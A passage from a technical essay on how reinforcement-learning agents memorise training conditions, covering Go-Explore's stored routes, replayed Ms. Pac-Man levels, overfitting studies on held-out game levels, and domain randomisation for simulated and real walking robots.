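Saving progress makes the traffic route much too easy to find. Suppose the highway has ten lanes and a random attempt to cross a lane succeeds 30% of the time. A robot that has to start again after each failure crosses the whole highway in about one attempt in 170,000. Go-Explore saves the state after each successful lane and retries from there, so it needs only about 33 attempts at single lanes. Because this route earns the same reward in fewer steps than the bridge route, it replaces the bridge route in the archive. Every demonstration passed to the second phase may therefore go through the traffic.

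They suggest giving the second phase more demonstrations, hoping that some will use the bridge. That helps only if the search has kept such a route. In 2021, the same group proposed running the search many times with different random events. If cars arrive at different moments in each run, lucky paths through the traffic should differ, while the bridge route should keep reappearing. Grouping states into cells would help to recognise routes that are essentially the same. They left designing and testing such a method to future work.

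It is unclear how common such problems are. The Uber team at first could not make its longest *Pitfall* demonstrations robust. That could support Irpan, but the team suspected that the network could not tell apart some rooms that look alike and require different actions, because the backward algorithm starts it in the middle of the game with no memory of how it got there. Training on the same demonstrations without noise would help to distinguish the two explanations, because identical-looking rooms would still cause trouble.

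### Stored routes in Ms. Pac-Man

Go-Explore reminded Irpan of an earlier Atari result. In 2017, a Microsoft team announced a score of 1 million on *Ms. Pac-Man*, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The human high score was 266,330.

The agent's main idea, which did not involve memorising, was to divide the game's reward into parts, such as the points from different objects, and learn a separate estimate for each part (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*). The agent adds the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Each estimate depends on only a few features of the game, so it is easier to learn than a single estimate for everything.

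But the million-point score also relied on replaying stored trajectories. According to Irpan, the agent saved its actions whenever it completed a level and replayed them the next time it reached that level. Because the game was deterministic, it had to solve each level only once. He reads the team's graphs as showing about 25,000 points without replay, so replay multiplied the score by about 40.

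In the original *Pac-Man*, the ghosts followed complex but fixed routes, so a player could learn a winning sequence without watching the screen. *Ms. Pac-Man* added randomness to their movement (*Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World*, 2011). But the Atari emulator is deterministic (*Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*, 2020), so it brought back the kind of repetition that the designers of *Ms. Pac-Man* had tried to remove.

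Irpan objected in both cases that the headline score depended on a feature of the test that few other problems share. The comparison is less fair to Go-Explore in one respect, because Go-Explore uses its stored routes only for training. The *Ms. Pac-Man* agent replayed its routes during play, and sticky actions would presumably have made most of them fail.

### Higher scores under more noise

Later versions of Go-Explore were tested with no-op starts and sticky actions together. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) also introduced a version that never reloads a saved state. The 2021 scores below come from the preprint.

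| Version | Noise in the test | *Montezuma's Revenge*, with domain knowledge | *Montezuma's Revenge*, without | *Pitfall*, with domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Sticky actions | 281,264 | 33,836 | 20,527 |
| 2019 | Both kinds | 666,474 | 43,763 | 59,494 |
| 2021, with resets | Both kinds | 1,731,645 | 43,791 | 102,571 |
| 2021, without resets | Both kinds | 97,728 | – | 20,093 |

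The versions with resets now scored higher under both kinds of noise than the original networks had with no-op starts alone, so the incomplete recovery in 2018 did not mean that sticky actions capped scores below that level. The *Pitfall* result, close to the game's maximum of 112,000, also suggests that the earlier trouble with long demonstrations did not arise because the routes were impossible to follow reliably.

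The testing also became more careful. In 2019, the team tested each network at least five times with each of the 31 possible waits, instead of drawing waits at random. For both articles, they saved many copies of a network during training, picked the best performer and tested it again, so that a lucky first result would not count. The 2021 retest used 1,000 new episodes for each selected network.

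In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the default time limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, now limited the scores. Without that limit, one network often passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play. A fixed sequence of inputs could not survive sticky actions for nearly that long. The demonstrations in 2019 stopped at the end of the third level, but networks trained on them finished almost 50 levels on average. The later levels have nearly the same layout but different timing, so the networks were correcting their timing as they played, even if they had learned one route through the rooms.

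Ecoffet and colleagues also tried Go-Explore without domain knowledge on 11 games that were hard to explore or where programs had not yet beaten people. The robustified policies outscored the average human in all 11. They scored at least as high as the search's average in eight games and lower in three. The largest drop was in *Gravitar*, where the search averaged 13,385 points and the final policies averaged 7,588. Some of the search's points there may have depended on exact timing, as in the archery example, but the policies may also have failed to learn a route that was perfectly repeatable.

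This comparison slightly favours robustification because each final policy learned from ten searches and could follow the best of them, whereas the search score is an average over all runs.

Atari is also a fairly easy test of Irpan's objection. The games were made for people, who can't press a button on an exact frame, so most rewards should be reachable without perfect timing. For Q\*bert, the 2021 search found routes worth 999,975 points, close to the score from the blinking-platform bug. The team did not try to robustify these routes because earlier methods already played the game well. Doing so would have been a good test of whether the second phase can handle a reward that may depend on exact timing.

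"First return, then explore" tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only for putting the object on the right shelf. PPO trained for a billion frames without earning any reward. Go-Explore's search found a solution for every shelf within 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 attempts to make these solutions robust succeeded.

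Some of the search's solutions threw the object onto the shelf, while others set it down gently. The team chose ten demonstrations that had as little in common as possible, so the second phase had alternatives if one method proved unreliable. During robustification, they subtracted a point if the object left the shelf and kept the simulation running for up to 54 steps after a success, so a policy couldn't get full credit for a throw that bounced out again. The experiment was done only in simulation, so it didn't test how well such policies transfer to real robots, which Irpan had doubts about.

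### Exploring without resets

The version without resets responds more directly to Irpan, who had said that a solution with sticky actions throughout training and no control over the starting state would be worth attention. In this version, the search also trains a policy to return to a cell in the archive. The policy receives the screen and a goal, the next cell on the stored route. It earns 1 point for each goal it reaches and 3 points for the last cell on the route, in addition to the game's own rewards.

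The policy doesn't have to follow the route exactly. Reaching any of the nine cells after its current goal also counts, and the next goal moves forward to match, so a late jump doesn't ruin the attempt. If the policy takes longer than expected to reach a goal, it chooses its actions more randomly until it makes progress.

After reaching a cell, the program explores either by taking random actions or by giving the policy new goals nearby. Giving the policy goals led to the discovery of about four times as many cells, because the policy could reuse skills such as getting past an obstacle. The policy learns to act under noise from the beginning, so it needs no robustification phase.

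This should also help with the busy highway. Crossing through the traffic once by luck gives the policy a route to follow, but the cars move differently on the next attempt. The policy usually fails to repeat the crossing because it would have to get lucky in all ten lanes again. Crossing by the bridge works every time, so it is easier to learn.

The version without resets scored about a fifth as much on *Pitfall* as the version with them, and about an eighteenth as much on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the two versions had similar amounts of training, with 12 billion frames for the version without resets and about 11 billion for the two phases of the other. But the scores of the version without resets were still rising when training stopped. Its episodes in that game also ended when the player lost one life, a rule the team adopted to avoid a bug in the emulator. The difference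 in scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of noise alone, though the team did find in preliminary experiments that turning off sticky actions made the problem much easier.

This version's score of 97,728 was still more than eight times the best earlier result under comparable noise, so Go-Explore's success did not come only from resets. But both tests of this version used domain knowledge to define the cells, and it is unknown how well it would do with cells defined by shrunken screens. A policy also cannot return to every situation. In poker, for example, no sequence of actions reliably leads to a hand with two aces.

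Even this version can store a route that worked once by luck, because it replaces the old route as soon as a new one scores higher. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest recording how often the policy succeeds in returning to each cell, and keeping the old route until the new one has proved reliable. They did not need this for the two Atari games and did not test it. Flageat and colleagues address the same problem by retesting stored solutions.

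## Memorised levels: what noise in the actions does not detect

The networks that Go-Explore trained for *Montezuma's Revenge* played for hours despite sticky actions, but the rooms had the same layout in every episode. Those scores don't measure how well the networks would play in rearranged rooms. A policy may correct its slips in the levels it has practised and still fail in any other. To test for this, experimenters need *held-out levels*, which they use only for testing.

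### Mazes with separate training and test levels

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) uses a maze game to compare testing on held-out levels with testing under noise. Each maze has two diamonds worth 1 point each, two objects to avoid, worth −1 each, and a key that is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. A perfect score is therefore 2.1. The player loses 0.01 points for walking into a wall and 1 point for failing to take the key within 200 steps. The network sees the whole map. The easiest version is an empty 9-by-9 room. Of the two 13-by-13 versions, one has eight blocks and the other has winding tunnels.

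Each level has a number, its *seed*, that determines where everything starts. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on levels from a separate pool of seeds. The same generator produced the training and test levels, so the test levels were no harder on average.

They also created a version in which a virtual coin flip decided, for each training level, whether each object's reward changed sign. A diamond might add points in one level and subtract them in the next, but the flips stayed the same whenever a level came up again. No general rule about diamonds can help in these levels, so a high training score proves that the network has memorised them. The test levels kept their ordinary rewards.

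The table shows average scores in the empty room for the three networks with the best training scores out of 20.

| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, every group had a perfect training score, but the test scores ranged from −0.1 to 2.1. With random rewards, the networks still scored 2.0 on 1,000 training levels. Each level has five objects, so the networks must have memorised most of about 5,000 arbitrary signs.

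### Noise tests on memorised mazes

Zhang and colleagues then tested networks on their own training levels with noise that was absent during training. The noise was sticky actions with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, random starting positions for the player, or both. In the empty room, networks that failed on new levels kept high scores under all three conditions. The networks trained on random rewards, which had certainly memorised their levels, also kept high scores.

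One network trained on ten tunnel mazes shows how this can happen. In a maze it had practised, it collected both diamonds and the key in 32 steps. With sticky actions, it made several wrong moves, corrected them, and finished the same maze in 46 steps with almost the same score. In a new maze, it took one object, then stayed in a corner until time ran out. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but they fit the average scores.

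This network also got stuck in a practised maze when it started from an unfamiliar corner. Random starts can therefore expose memorising that sticky actions miss, but not reliably. A network trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards had memorised only which objects to take in each maze. It could still find its way from a distant starting position because it had learned to move around mazes in general.

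More noise didn't reveal memorisation either. At a stickiness of 99%, the network trained on ten mazes still collected both diamonds in a practised maze. Zhang and colleagues mainly used a variant that repeats the action the agent *chose* one step earlier, not the action the game last *executed*, so 99% stickiness amounts to an almost constant delay of one step. If the game repeats the last executed action instead, a new action takes effect after 99 steps on average, which is half the episode. All the networks failed under that condition, including those trained on 10,000 levels. At every setting, networks trained on ten levels scored nearly the same on their own training levels as networks trained on 10,000 did on theirs.

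### Noise during training

Noise during training helped Zhang and colleagues' networks only a little. Random starts slightly raised test scores in the empty room, as did sticky actions. The networks could still learn random rewards almost perfectly. In the room with blocks, combining the two kinds of noise made large sets of random levels harder to memorise, but in the tunnels it made no significant difference to training scores.

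Random actions gave a more encouraging result in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs from left to right past pits and moving obstacles to reach a coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 500 levels and replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones. This raised scores on new levels by more than any of the four standard remedies for overfitting they tried, which included penalties on large weights and covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles.

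The two results may differ because the games require the player to know different things. In CoinRun, the right action depends mostly on the obstacle just ahead. Random disturbance during training makes the player meet the same obstacles at more distances and speeds, and new levels contain many of those situations. In the mazes, the right action depends on where the diamonds and walls are across the whole map, and disturbing the player's actions doesn't change that layout. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of noise to vary substantially between games.

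The CoinRun result is a good reason to train with noise. But a high score under noise is not evidence that a policy can play new levels, because the mazes are clear counterexamples.

### What a slip changes and what a new level changes

Random actions and sticky actions move the player to nearby positions but leave the level unchanged, so the policy visits more states around its usual path. A new level changes the task, because the diamond that was on the left may now be on the right, behind a wall.

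The empty room is small enough for a network to learn to handle slips without learning the game. If all 81 cells are usable, the player can be in any of them, and each of the four objects other than the key is either present or gone. That makes at most 81 × 2⁴ = 1,296 states per level, or 12,960 for ten levels. Training lasted up to a billion steps, an average of over 70,000 per state. The policy also chose its actions partly at random, so even without added noise it practised many positions off its best path.

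However often the player slips in those ten levels, it can reach only those 12,960 states. But there are about 234 billion ways to put the player and five objects in different cells of the room. A policy could therefore respond perfectly in all of those states and still have no useful rule for other arrangements.

A policy that has memorised its training levels is closed-loop, since it finds the player on the map and chooses an action to match. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a "soft" lookup table, which tolerates small changes. The Brute, by contrast, treated any visible change as a new history. Held-out levels expose a policy's dependence on particular layouts, which sticky actions do not detect because they test for dependence on one trajectory. Researchers testing robot arms similarly change the layout by moving objects on a table.

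### Progress along a fixed sequence of levels

Many video games present the same levels in the same order, so a learning program can make steady progress by memorising each level in turn. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Procgen, 16 games that generate new, deterministic levels from seeds. They regard sticky actions as a superficial remedy for memorising, because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical states.

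In each game, PPO agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began at the first level and moved to the next each time the agent completed one, ending when it failed. This roughly imitates how agents train on Atari games. In the test, the agents played levels in random sequences.

In most of the games, training scores rose as the agents became competent at the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues call this "an illusion of meaningful progress", because test scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

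The training curve is misleading because it counts completed levels, whether the agent completed them by skill or by memory. Suppose an agent completes 18 levels on average before failing. If it has the same chance q of completing any level, then q/(1 − q) = 18, so q is about 95%, which would make it an excellent player. But an agent that has memorised the first 18 levels and fails at the nineteenth gets the same score. Memorising also produces a curve that rises gradually, because the agent can practise a later level only after it has learned to complete the earlier ones.

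Cobbe and colleagues plot the gap between training and test scores without giving exact figures, but the scales of their graphs show roughly how large it is. In the four games below, completing a level earns 10 points. They also trained agents with the screen hidden, to see what score is trivially achievable on a single level. The last column is an estimate, based on those results, of what a blind agent would score on a random sequence, assuming it has the same chance of completing each level.

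| Game | Highest mark on the score scale | Equivalent in completed levels | Estimated score of a blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 180 | 18 | 10 |
| Ninja | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Leaper | 75 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Heist | 32 | 3 | 5 |

If the training curves come close to the top of their scales, agents in Maze and Ninja scored many times what a blind agent would, while the Heist agents made little progress even in training. These comparisons are rough. CoinRun's scale goes up to 1,200, apparently equivalent to 120 levels, which is hard to reconcile with Cobbe and colleagues' remark that agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game.

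In the easier version of CoinRun, a blind agent earned half the maximum score for a level. Like JERK in Sonic, it could get far by running and jumping without looking. A held-out score should therefore be compared with a blind agent's score before it counts as evidence that a policy uses what it sees.

### How many levels are enough

In a separate experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained Procgen agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, choosing a level at random for each episode. The agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost all the games, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) gives a lower figure, 500 to 1,000 levels, for when agents begin to generalise to new ones. The figures are compatible because an agent can play new levels fairly well while still playing its practised ones better.

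The number of training levels needed to generalise depends on the game and the network. In Zhang and colleagues' empty room, 1,000 levels brought the test score within 0.1 of the training score, but the tunnels required more than 1,000. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which uses a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, the gap between training and test scores became narrow at about 1,000 training seeds. In the original CoinRun experiments, a small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000.

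Memorising becomes harder with more levels partly because the agent practises each one less. In the original CoinRun experiments, an agent that received a new level in every episode saw about 2 million levels during training. At that rate, an agent with 500 levels plays each one about 4,000 times, while an agent with 16,000 plays each one about 125 times. With less practice on each level, the agent improves sooner by learning a rule that works in many levels than by learning a separate solution for each.

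In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised scores even on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because the agent learns skills on easy levels and then uses them on harder ones.

### Four computer networks

The same problem appeared more recently in network security. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) trained agents to break into simulated computer networks, as security professionals break into real ones to find weaknesses before criminals do. Each network had five to eight computers, and the agent had to gain full control of two of them, gaining 100 points for each. It lost 1 point each time it scanned a computer to find out what software it ran, and 3 points each time it attempted an attack. Each attack worked only against particular software.

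Simon and colleagues trained one set of PPO agents on four fixed networks and another on networks that the simulator regenerated for every episode. The first set averaged 195 points on the four training networks, but they report that it failed catastrophically on 100 new ones. The second set averaged 167 points both in training and on new networks.

In the fixed networks, even the right attack failed at random 10% of the time, so no fixed list of actions could succeed on every run. But a failed attack leaves the network unchanged, so the agent can try again, and it can still memorise which attack works on which computer. Sticky actions in the mazes had the same weakness, because they interrupted the player without moving the diamonds.

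The agents trained on varied networks scored 28 points less in training, but they did not necessarily learn worse policies. On an unfamiliar network, an agent has to lose points by scanning or risk attacks that don't fit, whereas an agent that already knows the network can go straight to the right attack. Training time may also explain some of the difference, since the agents on fixed networks settled after 250,000 steps and the others needed the full million.

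### Is the problem just a lack of data?

One could object that these experiments show a shortage of training levels rather than a fault in the policies, since many different rules fit four networks or ten mazes equally well. Adding levels often solves the problem without changing the learning method. In the empty room, the same method scored −0.1 on new levels after training on ten levels and 2.1 after training on 10,000. The objection is correct for the networks trained on random rewards, because their training contained no rule that could help on the test.

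Performance on new levels depends on the network's architecture as well as the number of training levels. After training on 1,000 ordinary levels in the empty room, Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks scored 2.0 on new levels and their fully connected networks scored 1.6, though both had perfect training scores. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole map, so what it learns about a diamond in one place carries over to others, whereas a fully connected network has to learn much of this separately for each place.

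Zhang and colleagues also tried larger convolutional networks, which memorised 10,000 levels with random rewards better than the fully connected networks did, scoring 1.6 compared with 1.3. With ordinary rewards, these larger networks still did better on new levels than the fully connected ones, so the convolutional networks didn't generalise better just because they were worse at memorising. In CoinRun, a deeper network also did better on new levels than a shallower one trained on the same 500 levels.

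*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) describes an agent with a memory that trained on 128 mazes but saw only its own location, not the walls or the goal. Hiding them removed most of the details that a network could use to tell levels apart, yet the agent still memorised its training trajectories, and its test score never rose above that of the untrained network. A useful general strategy did exist, because an agent that keeps following one wall in a maze without loops will eventually find the goal, although it may take a long time.

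A lack of data and a faulty policy can therefore both explain the gap. Having few levels makes memorising easy, but the learning method also affects whether the policy memorises them. If the gap closes when the same method trains on more levels, more data is a sufficient remedy. If another method does better on the same levels, the first method failed to use information those levels contained.

Whether memorising is a fault also depends on the job. Zhang and colleagues compare it to human muscle memory, which lets people act quickly but can fail after a small change. Their example is a bicycle whose front wheel turns the opposite way from the handlebars, which can take an experienced cyclist months to learn to ride. A controller that will only work in one unchanging place may not need to generalise, but an agent for testing network security does, because the networks it meets will differ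 from those in its training.

The held-out levels in these experiments came from the same generator as the training levels, so a good score on them is weak evidence of performance on other kinds of levels. Procgen's levels are also deterministic once they begin, so its test doesn't directly measure recovery from slips. Running held-out levels with sticky actions would test both recovery and generalisation to new levels, and comparing those scores with scores on the same levels without noise would show how much of any drop was due to the slips.

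## Walking robots: gaits fitted to one simulation, and gaits that use no sensors

Most learned robot controllers are trained in a simulator. Running the finished policy on the real robot is a kind of held-out test, because no simulator reproduces the robot and the ground exactly. Roboticists call this mismatch the *reality gap*. A policy that depends on the details of one simulation can fail on the robot, much as a replayed button sequence fails in a slightly altered game. Roboticists were already using noise to address this problem in the 1990s.

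### A small robot evolved under three levels of noise

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and measure the light around it. They built a simulator from equations for the robot's movement and sensors, and fitted the constants to measurements of the real robot. In the simulator, they used an evolutionary algorithm to develop small neural networks for two tasks. One was to drive around an arena without hitting anything, and the other was to drive towards a lamp.

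They compared three levels of noise in the simulated sensors and motors: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. Five runs per task at each level gave 30 controllers, which they loaded onto the robot. They marked each controller out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. The table shows the averages.

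| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Seeking light: quality | Seeking light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Over both tasks, the average mark for the match was 5.9 without noise, 7.9 with the measured amount of noise and 6.1 with twice that amount. The marks are subjective, and Jakobi and colleagues judged their own controllers, so small differences mean little.

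In simulation, one controller evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees. The simulated robot always reacted identically to the same situation, so it could circle the arena forever and score well. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it could not settle into the circuit. Its network was also blind on one side, which had not mattered on the perfect circuit, and the real robot hit things. The controller had exploited the simulation's determinism even though it used its sensors throughout.

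The other failure came from too much noise. A light-seeking controller evolved with double noise scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how closely the real robot matched that behaviour. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side, which turned the robot towards the lamp. But when the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, and the network treated readings below a certain threshold as no light. In the simulator, random fluctuations occasionally lifted both readings over that threshold together, which drove the robot forward. The real robot jittered from side to side, crept forward, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

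A small change in noise can have a large effect on such a mechanism. Suppose each true reading is two standard deviations of the real noise below the threshold. Each sensor then crosses the threshold on 2.3% of readings, and both cross together on 0.05%, or about once every three minutes at ten readings a second. If the noise doubles, the threshold is only one standard deviation away, so each sensor crosses it on 16% of readings and both cross together about once every four seconds.

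Training under noise therefore doesn't guarantee a robust policy, because the policy can come to depend on the noise. A tester who only adds disturbance would miss this, so the test also has to include runs with less noise than the training had.

The amount of noise also affected which controllers survived selection. Each score came from only two trials, so an unreliable controller could score well by luck, as happened with the Q\*bert bug. Without noise, evolution tended to produce strategies that scored either extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. With double noise, scores again depended on luck, because the same controller could score very differently in two evaluations.

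### Gaits that work only near their own path

Wheels keep a robot upright whatever its controller does, but a walking robot can fall. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, studied simulated bodies from a standard set of benchmark tasks. Their simplest policy had no hidden layers and computed the motor torques a directly from the observed joint positions and speeds s:

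a = Ws + b

Here W is a table of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. Training added some random variation to the torques. The policy scored 5,234 on the two-legged walker, compared with 5,594 for a published neural network, and 6,440 on the humanoid, compared with 6,482.

The policy is closed-loop, but the walker still fell after small pushes and couldn't get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the benchmark, which starts each episode with the body upright and close to its walking posture, and ends the episode early if the body gets into a bad position. A successful gait settles into a *limit cycle*, a loop of postures and speeds that the body repeats with every stride. The policy gets nearly all its practice near that loop. Likewise, a simulated swimmer could not turn back to its course after the researchers changed its heading.

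They then redesigned the tasks. The walker sometimes started lying on the ground, the swimmer and the four-legged Ant started facing in random directions, and episodes no longer ended early. They gave the walker a new reward at each step:

reward = v − 3(h − h\*)² − 0.1|a|²

where v is its forward speed, h the height of its torso, h\* the desired height and |a| the size of its action. The height term is needed because a fall no longer ends the episode, so the walker has to have another reason to stand up. They also changed some physical properties, such as mass and the strength of the joints.

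Policies trained this way learned to get up and then walk. To test them, Rajeswaran and colleagues pushed the walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second, turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each body travelled. Training had included no pushes. Policies trained from varied starts did best, including against policies trained from narrow starts without early endings. The latter comparison is more useful because it separates the effect of the starts from that of the rule for ending episodes.

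Varied starts worked better for walkers than for Atari programs, which can memorise a sequence for each start. A walker that starts in many positions on the ground passes through many postures while getting up, and a push is likely to leave it in a similar posture. It has therefore practised the kind of recovery that the test requires.

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) examined how many different starts a policy needs. They used PPO to train a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box. A random seed fixed the starting state and the position of the box. They trained on 1 to 100 seeds and tested on 100 others. One further test multiplied the numbers describing the starting state by 100, and another added random errors with a variance of 0.2 to everything the policy observed. Scores closer to zero are better.

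| Training seeds | New seeds | Starting state multiplied by 100 | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99 | −110 | −115 |
| 2 | −74 | −85 | −100 |
| 5 | −52 | −65 | −106 |
| 10 | −53 | −71 | −103 |
| 100 | −50 | −59 | −94 |

Five seeds were nearly as good as 100 for this task, whereas the maze and platform games had needed hundreds or thousands of levels. The number needed rose quickly as the task became more complicated. With five boxes and a signal showing which one counted, the policies overfitted even with 100 seeds.

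Practice with more starts helped much less when the observations were noisy. The advantage of 100 seeds over one fell from 49 points to 21, and the policy trained on five seeds did slightly worse than the one trained on two. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau see a similar trend in both tests, which is true if only the smallest and largest numbers of seeds are compared. But a robot also has to cope with unreliable sensors, and a policy that has learned to throw at unfamiliar boxes hasn't necessarily learned to do that.

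### Why foot contact magnifies small differences

Walking is harder to make robust than throwing because a standing leg behaves like a pole balanced on its end. If the body leans slightly too far, gravity pulls it further in the same direction. For a body whose centre of mass is at height h, an uncorrected error grows over a time t by a factor of about

e^(t·√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 0.9 m and half a second per step, the factor is 5.2 per step. If the feet keep landing exactly where the plan put them, three steps multiply the error by about 140, which turns 1 mm into 14 cm.

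This growth is smooth, so a policy that detects the error early can correct it by moving the next foot. But contact with the ground also produces abrupt changes, so two nearly identical states can lead to quite different ones a moment later. A toe that just clears a ridge completes its swing, but a millimetre lower it catches and stops. Similarly, a foot grips only while the horizontal force on it stays below the friction coefficient times the vertical force. With a coefficient of 0.6 and 300 newtons of vertical force, the foot holds at 179 newtons of horizontal force and slides at 181.

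A simulator has to approximate all this with a simplified rule for contact, and a gait can fit that rule too closely. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that errors in modeling ground contact make walking policies significantly worse. It adds that many simulators don't let researchers vary properties such as contact softness during training.

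### Training on many slightly different robots

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, a form of training-time noise in which the simulator varies the physics. Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest score in one simulation. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average score over many:

maximise E[ score(π, p) ], where p is a random draw of friction, masses, motor properties and so on.

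A sticky action lasts only a moment, but a heavy leg or a slippery floor typically lasts for the whole episode. A policy with a memory of recent observations can therefore infer something about the robot's current body.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives a typical list of randomisations for Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet. The simulator varied the friction and shape of the ground, the friction in the joints, the centre of mass, and the mass and inertia of each part. It added errors to the sensor readings, and it started the joints at random positions and speeds to avoid overfitting to one initial condition, the problem Rajeswaran and colleagues had found in the benchmarks.

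A simulator score can reveal little about whether a policy needs randomised training. One example is a robot bicycle, which has to balance as a walking robot does. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained and tested without any randomisation had a 95% survival rate at one level of the simulated course, compared with 91% and 94% for two policies trained with randomisation. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and immediate falls.

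Randomisation works best when the real robot falls within the range of simulated ones. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that payloads and friction in use often lie outside that range, and that policies then perform worse. They instead adapt a learned model of the robot's dynamics to the conditions the robot meets. They report that a two-legged robot coped with a load of 80% of its weight and with an oiled surface.

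Engineers may learn which training conditions to vary only after the robot misbehaves. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to move in a human style, reports that the Unitree G1's ankles were too stiff in a first trial, so the team added rough terrain to the training. For another humanoid, Atlas, they varied joint friction because its ankle mechanism tended to stick.

Cha and colleagues argue that the problem lies deeper than the choice of ranges. They show that changing a simulator's physical parameters has the same effect as adding an extra torque at each joint:

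normal dynamics = motor torque + τ(s; p)

The extra torque τ depends on the robot's state s and the parameters p, but the simulator's equations fix its form. If real motors have a kind of friction that the equations leave out, no setting of the parameters can produce it. Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque with a small neural network. They draw the network's weights at random for each episode rather than training them, so the policy is trained under a different arbitrary distortion of the physics each time, up to a maximum size. They report that policies trained this way withstood unfamiliar conditions better than existing methods, both in simulation and on TOCABI, a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid.

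### What randomisation costs

A policy that has to work on every floor can't use all the grip of a high-friction one. Suppose the friction coefficient is known to be 0.8. The robot can then push off hard enough to accelerate at 0.8g, or 7.8 metres per second squared. If the coefficient could be anything from 0.4 to 1.0 and the robot can't measure it, the hardest push that is sure not to slip gives 3.9 metres per second squared. On the floor with a coefficient of 0.8, that push uses half the available grip.

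*Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (Xiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of caution in four-legged robots. Widening the range of physical parameters lowered the reward at the end of training. The robots also carried their bodies lower, as a precaution against unpredictable disturbances. Xiao and colleagues give much the same explanation as in the friction example, that the policy can't observe all the parameters and so has to allow for bad ones.

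The researchers recovered some of the lost performance by training in two stages. First they trained an ideal policy in a simulator with fixed physics, along with a model that predicts the next sensor readings. Then they trained a second policy under randomisation, with the ideal policy's suggested action and the predicted readings as extra inputs. They scaled down uncertain predictions. The second policy could use or ignore the suggested action. When they instead added that action directly to the second policy's output, training collapsed partway through.

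On smooth slopes, the two-stage method reduced the squared error in the robot's velocity from 0.170 to 0.120. On stairs, it reduced that error from 2.371 to 0.992, though the turning error rose slightly. For ground with discrete obstacles, Xiao and colleagues list the same errors for their method as on smooth slopes, which may be a copying mistake. Both policies in this comparison trained under randomisation, so the results show that some of the accuracy lost to randomisation was avoidable, but they don't show how much was lost in total.

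The two stages resemble Go-Explore's search and robustification. *HuMBLE* uses a similar order for a different reason. Its teacher policy spends the first half of training on flat ground so that it can learn the style of the human movements before uneven terrain interferes.

Doubled noise harmed the Khepera in a different way. Its light-seeking controller stopped working when the noise was removed, while Xiao and colleagues' robots became cautious, which makes them slower but not wrong. Both results are reasons to choose the amount of randomness by testing on the real robot instead of adding as much as the policy can tolerate.

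### Walking with oscillators

If slight errors grow so quickly and policies need so much varied practice to correct them, a controller that ignores its surroundings should do very badly. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, found that it often doesn't. Their controller moves each joint back and forth according to a formula:

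q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

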